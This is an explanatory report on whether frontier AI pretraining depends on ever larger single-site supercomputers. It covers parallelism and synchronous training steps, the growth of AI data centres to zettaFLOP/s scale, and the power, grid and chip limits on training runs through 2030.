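# Does frontier AI training depend on ever larger single supercomputers, and what physical limits apply?

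## What does it mean to train a model in step on one machine?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They are neural networks, which are long chains of matrix multiplications with hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI set these parameters by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

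Developers have mostly pretrained their models on one machine, meaning many thousands of chips on a single campus, joined by fast cables and all working on the same small piece of the training at the same time. The amount of arithmetic used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a summary by the research institute Epoch AI. If the machine has to grow along with the arithmetic, its power supply, its heat or the speed of signals inside it might eventually stop the growth. Whether that is likely depends on some quantities that are easy to confuse.

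### Work, speed and precision

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. This report measures the total work of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Other sources usually write "FLOPS" for speed and "FLOPs" for total work, but not consistently.

The prefix exa means 10^18 (a billion billion), zetta means 10^21 and yotta means 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run on public record, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 yottaFLOP. A yottaFLOP/s machine working at full speed would finish that run in 500 seconds, so a run of this size does not require one.

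Speed also depends on how many digits the machine keeps. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, a 16-bit number two or three, and an 8-bit number roughly one. Shorter numbers take up less memory, take less time to send over the cables and need smaller multiplying circuits, so a chip built for them can do far more operations per second. Scientists who simulate the climate or a nuclear explosion often need the long numbers, because rounding errors can build up over many steps. Developers can train a neural network with less precise arithmetic because each update is approximate anyway, and they keep a few running totals that are sensitive to rounding at higher precision.

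The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the TOP500, is geared to scientific computing. It scores each machine on Linpack, a program that solves a system of n linear equations in about (2/3)n^3 operations. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* exclude any method that calculates in less than full 64-bit arithmetic, even if it then refines a rough answer. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, reaches 2.198 exaFLOP/s on this test, which kept it in first place in November 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On a related test that allows mixed precision, TOP500 (2026) recorded 7.92 exaFLOP/s for the same machine in June.

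LineShine has only general-purpose processors. The gap is much wider at JUPITER, a German machine whose Nvidia chips also suit AI work. Its Linpack score is 1.000 exaFLOP/s, but EuroHPC JU (2025), the European Union's supercomputing body, lists its AI speed as up to 80 exaFLOP/s. That figure assumes 8-bit numbers and sparse matrices, where half the entries are zero and the chip skips them. With ordinary matrices, the speed is up to 40 exaFLOP/s.

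AI supercomputers are usually compared by their peak speed at 16-bit precision. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure for several hundred systems from 2019 to 2025, when training moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and a peak of 200 exaFLOP/s (2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s). All 500 machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list together score 19.57 exaFLOP/s, according to *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* in Tom's Hardware. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Colossus figure is a theoretical 16-bit maximum and the TOP500 total is a sum of measured 64-bit results.

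Even a single AI machine's speed depends on the numerical precision used. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the speed of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, twice the 16-bit speed of Colossus with the same number of chips. The post also describes 8-bit as the likely mainstream choice for frontier pretraining now.

### One synchronous step

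Training proceeds in steps, each of which ends with one update of the parameters. The developer chooses a batch size, the number of tokens that the network processes before each update. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, went up to 63 million tokens for its V3 model, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Suppose that the machine holds many identical copies of the model. A step then goes like this:

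1. The machine splits the batch and gives each copy a different share.
2. In the forward pass, each copy runs its share through the network's layers from first to last, predicts every next token and computes the loss, a number for how badly the predictions missed.
3. In the backward pass, each copy works from the last layer back to the first and calculates, for every parameter, how a small change would raise or lower the loss. The full list of these values is the gradient.
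4. In the all-reduce, the chips add up the gradients from all the copies, and every copy receives the total.
5. Each copy shifts its parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The copies began the step identical and have now applied the same gradient, so they end it identical too.
6. The next batch begins.

In the forward pass, each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass adds another 4 because it needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*). A pretraining run therefore takes about 6 FLOP × parameters in use × tokens. Epoch AI's researchers sketched a future run with 4 trillion parameters in use for each token and 2,000 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP for that run,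 close to the 5 × 10^28 they budgeted.

The all-reduce is the step in which every copy depends on every other. For example, four chips might each hold a list of four numbers and need the entry-by-entry sum of all four lists. Chip 1 collects the first number from each of the other three chips and adds them to its own, chip 2 does the same with the second numbers, and so on. Each chip then sends its total to the other three. Each chip therefore receives three numbers to add and three totals, or six numbers for a list of four. With more chips, the amount received per entry rises from 1.5 numbers towards a limit of two.

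Adding up the shares gives the same gradient, apart from rounding, as a single chip would have computed from the whole batch, so the split does not change what the model learns. But the chips have to wait for one another. No copy can start on the next batch until it has the total, so one slow chip or congested cable holds up all the rest. This is called synchronous training, or training in step. A developer cannot avoid the waiting by running later steps early, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, and within a step each layer needs the output of the layer before it. In Epoch AI's sketch, each batch holds 1.1 billion tokens, so the run takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, the machine has to complete a step every 4.8 seconds.

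### Four ways to divide the work

Giving every chip its own copy of the model works only if the model fits on one chip. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, which take up 4 terabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 50 chips, and the gradients and other working data would need more. Developers therefore combine several kinds of parallelism, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count four.

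The arrangement in the steps above is called data parallelism. Each copy of the model processes a different share of the batch, and the copies add up their gradients. A single copy may be spread over a hundred chips or more.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across several chips. Each chip holds a slice of the same layer and computes part of its output, and the chips must combine these parts before the calculation can go on.

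Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. One chip or group of chips holds the first few layers, another holds the next few, and the data passes through them in order. The machine splits the batch into small portions to keep the later stages from sitting idle.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Behemoth, for example, uses 288 billion of its 2 trillion. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each token. The experts are on different chips, so tokens must travel to their selected experts and back.

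Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the list is complete because a single matrix multiplication can be split only by data or tensor parallelism. Any further parallelism has to place different multiplications on different chips, whether those multiplications come from different layers or from the same layer.

These kinds of parallelism can be combined, and their chip counts multiply. For example, a machine could split each layer across 8 chips, divide the model's layers into 16 stages, and run 1,024 copies of the model, using 8 × 16 × 1,024 = 131,072 chips.

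How close together the chips need to be depends mostly on how often they exchange data. Tensor parallelism is the most demanding because it requires exchanges at every layer in both the forward and backward passes. Expert parallelism requires them at every layer that contains experts. In pipeline parallelism, chips exchange data only between consecutive stages. Data parallelism requires a gradient exchange only once per batch, but that exchange covers the entire model. Engineers therefore keep chips that share a layer as close together as they can, often in the same rack, and use data parallelism across longer distances.

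### How fast a machine does one run need?

No machine does useful training work at its peak speed. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and while a pipeline fills and drains. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that goes into useful training work. Epoch AI assumes 30% in its sketch, while the LessWrong estimate uses 40%.

To finish a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a machine would have to sustain 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 58 exaFLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, its peak would have to be about 190 exaFLOP/s.

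That is almost the 16-bit peak of Colossus. The 100 days and the 30% are round assumptions, so the agreement shows only that the sizes are plausible. A single chip of the same kind, with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, would need more than 50,000 years. LineShine would need two years even if it sustained its mixed-precision score throughout.

Grok 4's training run is the largest on public record, but there may be larger ones, since developers usually keep these figures secret. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them far less, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the announcement, noted that the biggest models could still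 have used more. The LessWrong estimate puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP, but an outsider inferred that figure from the hardware the company probably had. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is still a reasonable example to use.

### Three claims that often pass for one

People who doubt that frontier training can keep growing may have any of three things in mind.

One limit is on total compute. The world makes only so many chips and generates only so much electricity, and a developer has only so much money and time. This limit would apply wherever the chips were located.

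A campus needs a grid connection or its own power plant, as well as cooling, land and permits. A single site may also run short of these while the country as a whole has plenty.

The last is that training needs a single site, because chips that are far apart cannot exchange data fast enough to work on the same model. Epoch AI disputes a version of this, which it describes as the conventional wisdom about large pretraining runs.

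The familiar worry that AI progress will stall once nobody can build a bigger supercomputer is justified only if the last two claims are both true. If one campus cannot get more power but training can span several, the developer can build the next campus somewhere else. If training has to stay in one place, that limits progress only once the site can't grow any further. The claim that training needs one site also combines two separate conditions, being in one place and being in step. Distant sites might keep in step over fast enough cables, and groups of chips might train without keeping in step at all.

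## How large are training machines now, and does the trend lead to zettaFLOP/s and yottaFLOP/s?

The computation in a training run equals the machine's sustained speed multiplied by the length of the run, so if computation grows fivefold a year, speed or length has to grow too. According to Epoch AI, frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Speed would therefore have to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

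But runs can't keep getting longer, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can overtake a rival whose run is still going. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. From then on, speed would have to rise by the full factor of five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training compute would have grown only 3.2 times a year if runs had stayed the same length, rather than the actual 4.8 times. If both growth rates continued, the largest runs would take a year by about March 2029.

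If every run also needs a single machine, that machine has to grow as fast as training speed does. This is consistent with past growth in training compute, which Pilz and colleagues attribute mostly to larger AI supercomputers.

Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that synchronous training of a large model on one site was "reaching a breaking point". The largest clusters then had about 100,000 chips, and developers were planning ones with more than 300,000. The obstacles they listed were mostly outside the machine: construction times, permits, regulations and power supply. They expected Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to join several campuses together, and did not expect AI progress to stall.

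Single sites have since grown about fifteenfold, so any break in the trend did not come from an inability to build them. It is harder to tell whether synchronous runs have grown as much, because developers rarely disclose how many chips a run used.

### How fast AI supercomputers grew from 2019 to 2025

The most careful public measurement of the trend is still by Pilz and colleagues. They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it stood on one continuous campus, used chips suited to training large models, and had at least 1% of the speed of the leading system when it began operating. They found about 500 such systems in company announcements, TOP500 entries, records of notable AI models and web searches. They calculated growth rates from only the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

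| Measure | Growth per year | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (16-bit) | 2.5× | 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 2.0× | 300 MW | 9 GW |

More chips and better chips contributed about equally to the growth in speed, each multiplying it by about 1.6 a year, for a total of roughly 2.5. Power demand rose so steeply because speed per watt improved by only 1.34 times a year, almost entirely through new chips. The speed of the fastest machine on the TOP500 list grew more slowly, by about 1.45 times a year between 1994 and 2023. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to specialised chips and, mainly, to companies' willingness to spend. They consider the chips and money needed for 2030 attainable, but doubt that the 9 GW of power is.

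The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and governments publish far more about their machines than companies do. The estimated growth rate for the ten fastest systems can still be accurate if many small systems are missing, but not if more than a few of the largest are.

Pilz and colleagues also found that, between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the speed that the largest known training runs required. The required speed grew 3.4 times a year and the machines' speed 3.0 times, a difference too small to be statistically significant. (These rates are higher than 2.5 because they cover only companies and count each chip at its fastest number format.) So for most of that period, no single run used the full capacity of the largest machine. Grok 4's run probably came much closer, if the estimate of its size is right.

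### The largest sites in late 2026

Colossus is no longer the largest. Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centres through satellite images, permits and other public records, and estimates their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same speed. Pilz and colleagues define this unit by 8-bit speed. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, so multiplying a site's H100-equivalents by that figure gives its peak speed in FLOP/s. The table lists the five largest sites at the end of November 2026.

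| Site | H100-equivalents | 8-bit peak | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 3.0 zettaFLOP/s | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 2.0 zettaFLOP/s | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1.6 zettaFLOP/s | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 1.5 zettaFLOP/s | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 1.5 zettaFLOP/s | 636 MW |

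SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to the power figures.

All five sites exceed one zettaFLOP/s, or 1,000 exaFLOP/s. New Carlisle was the first, growing from about 470,000 to 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders. Colossus 2 would pass the mark even in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 1.5 zettaFLOP/s. "ExaFLOP-scale" therefore no longer describes the peak speed of AI sites, although it still fits the 64-bit scores of scientific machines.

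These numbers are estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that about four in five of its power figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. If Colossus 2's speed were overestimated by that factor, it would still be above two zettaFLOP/s.

In September, Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 was running 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 440,000 of the newer GB300, according to the Chinese technology site 驱动之家 (*上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心*, 2026). As a rough check, dividing Epoch AI's figure by these 550,000 chips gives about 2.7 H100s per chip, which is plausible for that generation. Musk also promised another 660,000 chips by the end of December. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's projection of 1,531 MW for the finished site in 2027, since doubling the chips would roughly double the power.

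### A site is not necessarily one machine

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together, usually within 10 km, and have the same owner or operator, even if they don't share a network. *MLPerf Training v6.1*, from the German hardware magazine Hardwareluxx, describes the 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 as working together, but other reports suggest that they are not all on the same job. Musk said in April that the site was training seven models at once, the largest with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), citing a filing with the US securities regulator, reports that SpaceX also supplies Anthropic with computing power from the site under an agreement for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. If all of those are among the 550,000, SpaceXAI has about 225,000 left, with a combined 8-bit peak of 1.2 zettaFLOP/s.

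Public tests give only a lower bound on the size of the largest machine that works as one, because companies choose what they enter. The biggest entry in the latest round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI training, used 10,240 GB300 chips with a combined peak of roughly 55 exaFLOP/s. Grok 4's training run must have used a much larger machine.

### Known runs are far slower

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*. The run lasted 90 to 100 days (Lee 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*), so its sustained speed was about 2.4 exaFLOP/s, compared with 58 exaFLOP/s for a 100-day Grok 4 run.

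The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for training Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, which would average about 165 exaFLOP/s if training took three months. A later note in *My picture of the present in AI* lowers its estimate for the first Mythos model to perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as Grok 4.

Colossus 2's peak speed is therefore about 50 times the sustained speed of Grok 4's training run, the largest on public record. Utilisation explains only part of the gap, because even at 30% the whole site could repeat that run in less than a week, or do about 15 times as much work in 100 days.

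Developers use the rest to serve models to users, run reinforcement learning, and test ideas on a smaller scale before they commit to a long run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that a developer should be sure of the algorithm before making the large bet. The article also notes that Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller rivals.

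OpenAI's recent history also suggests that machine size was not always the constraint. In November 2026 the company published its models' scores for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining, even though the available machines were growing quickly. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text, and perplexity also depends on data and algorithms, so the scores can't show how large the runs were.

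So it is uncertain whether the largest training runs are still growing fivefold a year. If they had kept growing at that rate since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest would now take nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and none of the estimates above comes near that. Perhaps a developer has done such a run without disclosing it, or growth has slowed.

### What AMD means by zettascale and yottascale

The chipmaker AMD's forecasts seem to contradict these figures. In 2025 it predicted a zettascale supercomputer by 2035, drawing about half a gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD says zettascale supercomputers will need half a gigawatt to operate*. Five sites already have a higher peak than such a machine would.

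AMD's forecast of a zettascale machine probably refers to 64-bit arithmetic. It assumes that efficiency doubles every 2.2 years, from 3.2 billion FLOP/s per watt in the early 2010s to 2,140 billion in 2035. The starting point is close to the 4.5 billion that the most efficient TOP500 machine of 2013 achieved in 64-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 already reaches about 2,400 billion FLOP/s per watt used for computing. AMD's machine would be used for scientific simulation, so its date is a poor guide to AI training.

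Sellers can also reach zettaFLOP/s figures by counting lower-precision operations. Oracle advertises a cluster of 131,072 Blackwell chips at 2.4 zettaFLOP/s, or 18 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. That is nine times an H100's 8-bit speed, and Blackwell chips reach it only with 4-bit numbers and sparse matrices.

AMD, which sells AI chips, uses "yottascale" to describe the world's total AI compute, including data centres, personal computers, vehicles and robots, and says the path to it "isn't a single supercomputer". AMD's *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* (2026) puts the total at about 1 zettaFLOP/s in 2022 and nearly 100 zettaFLOP/s at the start of 2026, and AMD expects it to pass 10 yottaFLOP/s within five years. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of the Epoch AI data, counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. These would amount to about 40 zettaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, less than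 half of AMD's figure for about the same date. AMD does not state the arithmetic precision behind its figure.

### When might one site reach a yottaFLOP/s?

Colossus 2 would have to become about 340 times faster to reach a peak of one yottaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. The date depends on the growth rate:

- At 2.5 times a year, the long-run rate that Pilz and colleagues measured, a site would get there in about six years and four months, in the spring of 2033.
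- The record for the largest single site has recently doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, which is 3.3 times a year. At that rate, it would take a little under five years, until the autumn of 2031.

These dates are for peak speed. To sustain 1 yottaFLOP/s at 30% utilisation, the site would need a peak of 3.3 yottaFLOP/s, which adds about a year on either path.

Both dates are quite uncertain. The faster rate is based on less than two years of record holders, from August 2024 to May 2026, when companies were rushing to build their first sites of this size. Planned construction implies slower growth. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents, or 7.4 zettaFLOP/s, by January 2028. That is growth of only about 2.3 times a year from today's record.

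The faster rate, 3.3 times a year, also exceeds the growth in chip supply. The combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, so a site growing at the faster rate would hold an ever larger share of the world's total. If AMD's forecast is about right, a yottaFLOP/s site in 2031 would hold nearly a tenth of the world's AI compute, compared with perhaps a few per cent for Colossus 2 today.

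The date would also be about a year earlier, with no extra chips, if the owner counted speed as Oracle does, using 4-bit numbers and sparse matrices.

It is also unclear whether any training run will need such a site. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that campuses of 1 to 5 GW could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. Even the largest of these runs, spread over nine months, would need only about 13 zettaFLOP/s sustained. A nine-month run at a full yottaFLOP/s would use 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP, nearly 50,000 times as much as Grok 4's training. Fivefold growth a year would reach that amount in about 2032, but the largest runs may already have fallen behind that pace.

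The extrapolation also assumes that enough money and electricity will be available. If hardware costs follow their trend, the leading machine of 2033 would cost about $1.2 trillion. If chips' performance per watt keeps growing 1.34-fold a year, a yottaFLOP/s site in 2033 would need about 66 GW for computing alone, six times New York City's peak demand. Building it by the earlier date would require about 100 GW, because chips would have had less time to improve.

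## Can a single site get enough power, and do chips, money or time run out first?

A site drawing 66 GW is a long way off, but developers already struggle to find power for much smaller ones. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta planned and runs a 150 MW cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. They call electricity the industry's most significant bottleneck, ahead of chip supply. The United States added only 41 GW of generating capacity between 2023 and 2024, and a large campus needs its share of that at a single site.

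### Why power runs short in one place

Individual power plants have fairly little spare generating capacity. Epoch AI searched for US gas plants that stand idle much of the time, and the most it found in one place was about 800 MW, at a Maryland plant that runs only when local demand peaks. Most of the output of bigger plants probably has a buyer already. Amazon owns a campus next to a 2.5 GW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and has a contract for up to 960 MW of the plant's output. Two utilities challenged the deal, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs.

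If the power comes from further away, the site needs transmission lines. The strongest corridors in the United States, with two 765-kilovolt circuits, carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Higher capacity is physically possible, since some direct-current lines in countries such as China and India carry more than 10 GW. But a new US line usually takes about ten years. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* estimates that projected demand would require about 8,000 km of new high-voltage lines a year, ten times the current pace.

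Power plants and data centres must also wait in a queue to join the grid. Before connecting one, the operator simulates the flows at peak demand, looks for parts that would overload and works out the cost of upgrades. US operators mostly take requests in the order they arrive. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Epoch AI gives a similar wait for requests above 200 MW.

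Data centres have a separate queue, which in Texas alone held 143.5 GW of requests in October 2025. Demand on the state's main grid had never exceeded 85.9 GW. Much of this backlog will never be built. Developers withdrew 72% of the connection requests they had made since 2000, and some had requested connections for the same project in several places. Speculative requests still take up the grid operator's time, and when a developer withdraws one, the operator may have to redo the studies that came after it.

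Utilities also worry about stranded investment, meaning equipment they have paid for that no longer has a paying customer. Demand for AI could fall, or a young company such as OpenAI could go bankrupt and default on its contract. Epoch AI thinks utilities may therefore prefer several smaller customers in different regions, who would be easier to replace. A 10 GW site would use more electricity than some states, so a sudden change in its demand could also destabilise the regional grid.

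The largest AI sites already use as much power as the largest factories. The table, based on Epoch AI's figures, compares the power use of Colossus 2, including cooling and other overheads, with that of some other facilities.

| Facility | Power |
|---|---|
| Ma'aden aluminium smelter, Saudi Arabia | 1.2 GW |
| Aluminium smelter in Bahrain | 1.6 GW |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5–1.9 GW |
| Nuclear plant next to Amazon's Pennsylvania campus | 2.5 GW (output) |
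| Nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, 2024 | 5 GW |
| Grand Coulee Dam, the largest US power plant | 6.8 GW (output) |

The largest electrical capacity at a single site, counting only the supply to computing equipment, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, by about mid-2028 the largest site would need as much power as a top US transmission corridor can carry. Construction plans suggest this will happen at least a year later. A site can have more than one line, or its own power plant, so growth could continue past that point. But the 9 GW that Pilz and colleagues extrapolated for 2030 is more than any single US power plant produces.

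### Why synchronous training is an awkward load

Unlike a smelter, which draws a fairly steady current, a synchronous training run uses power in sharp swings. In every step, all the chips calculate at nearly full power and then exchange gradients, which leaves most of their circuits idle. During this exchange, the power draw of an H100 falls by 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of power supply. Because the chips do this at the same time, their swings add up instead of averaging out. Power plants cannot follow such changes. NVIDIA says that generators need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Local transformers and safety equipment are also ill-suited to these swings because engineers designed them for smooth industrial loads, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026).

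Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia recorded the power drawn by H100 racks during a large training job and split the signal into its frequencies (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*). Most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one swing every five seconds to three swings a second. The run in Epoch AI's sketch, with a step every 4.8 seconds, would be at the slow end of this range.

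The frequency matters because parts of the grid have their own natural frequencies. Small, regular pushes at one of these frequencies can build up into a large oscillation, as they do on a playground swing. Long transmission lines resonate below 1 hertz, and generators close to one another resonate between about 1 and 2.5 hertz. At about 7 hertz and above, the heavy shafts that connect turbines to generators can twist back and forth until the metal fatigues.

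Choukse and colleagues cite an incident from January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida set off a power oscillation that ended only after the operator took the unit out of service. The disturbance was about 200 MW at its source and caused no serious disruption, but a large training job's power draw could swing by more than that. Utilities may therefore limit how many megawatts a customer can add or drop per second, and how much of the variation can fall within the dangerous frequencies.

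A developer can smooth the swings in software by running extra work on idle chips. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that checks each chip's activity about every millisecond. When a chip's training work pauses, Firefly runs unneeded matrix multiplications until the work resumes. It could hold a chip at up to 100% of its rated power and slowed training by less than 5%. However, it wastes electricity, and its constant monitoring uses processor time.

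Hardware can also smooth some of these power swings. Nvidia's GB200 has settings that limit how quickly its power rises or falls, keep it above a minimum and delay the drop when work stops. Energy storage in the racks can absorb power during a pause and release it afterwards, which wastes less energy than those settings. The *EasyRider* power supply would spread a sudden 80% drop in the power drawn from the grid over tens of seconds.

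Meta has since used the software approach on a whole cluster. Its program runs continuously and backs off when it detects competition with the training job. Ardestani and colleagues report that it eliminated the training pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%. So power swings are a real engineering problem, but software can remove them at this scale with a small loss of performance. The published tests do not cover a run that fills a site of several gigawatts, where an error would do more damage.

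### Getting round the grid

xAI avoided the queue in Memphis by bringing its own generators. When the first Colossus opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines, as Works in Progress reports. Other developers have followed. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, describe on-site gas as the labs' way round an old and overloaded grid, and 62% of data centres are considering some form of off-grid power.

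The cost of building a power plant is not a major obstacle. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide. The H100 chips that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. A developer that has the chips but no electricity therefore has a strong reason to pay for a plant, even at several times the normal price.

Fuel is harder to arrange for large sites because several gigawatts of gas power require a major pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Most developers see their generators as temporary because the grid is more reliable and usually cheaper. On-site gas can get a site running years earlier, but it has not yet been the main supply for a site of 5 or 10 GW.

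Another answer is to use the existing grid more fully. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that US grids have 76 GW of spare capacity for new data centres, if the centres agree to reduce their demand for about 22 hours a year. The Council on Foreign Relations gives roughly 100 GW as the figure from this Duke University study, presumably with more hours of reduced demand.

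Training could tolerate such interruptions. Twenty-two hours is 0.25% of a year, and the chips may be able to slow down instead of stopping. In Meta's simulations, lowering the power limit of a GB200 from 1,200 to 1,000 watts cut its power use by 17% and its performance by 5%. However, a developer has to slow all the chips in a job evenly, because one slow chip holds up the others.

The 76 GW of spare capacity is strong evidence against a national power shortage, but much weaker evidence that one site can keep growing, because the capacity is scattered across the country. Epoch AI had to combine 23 gas plants in the eastern United States to reach 10 GW.

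Google is exploring a solar-powered data centre in orbit. Sunlight there delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, so panels that convert 30% of it to electricity would have to cover roughly 2.5 square kilometres to supply 1 GW. The data centre would also need large radiators, since there is no air or water to carry its heat away. Orbital data centres are unlikely to ease the power limits on training sites in the next few years.

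### Four limits on a training run in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints, including power, would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
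| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | No fixed supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The study concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and 400 times the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit and chips the second.

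To estimate the power for such a run, the researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips and needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. They expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would grow only about 200-fold, to around 6 GW.

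The chip estimate depends mainly on the production of fast memory and on packaging, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins processors to that memory. Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30–100% a year. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million.

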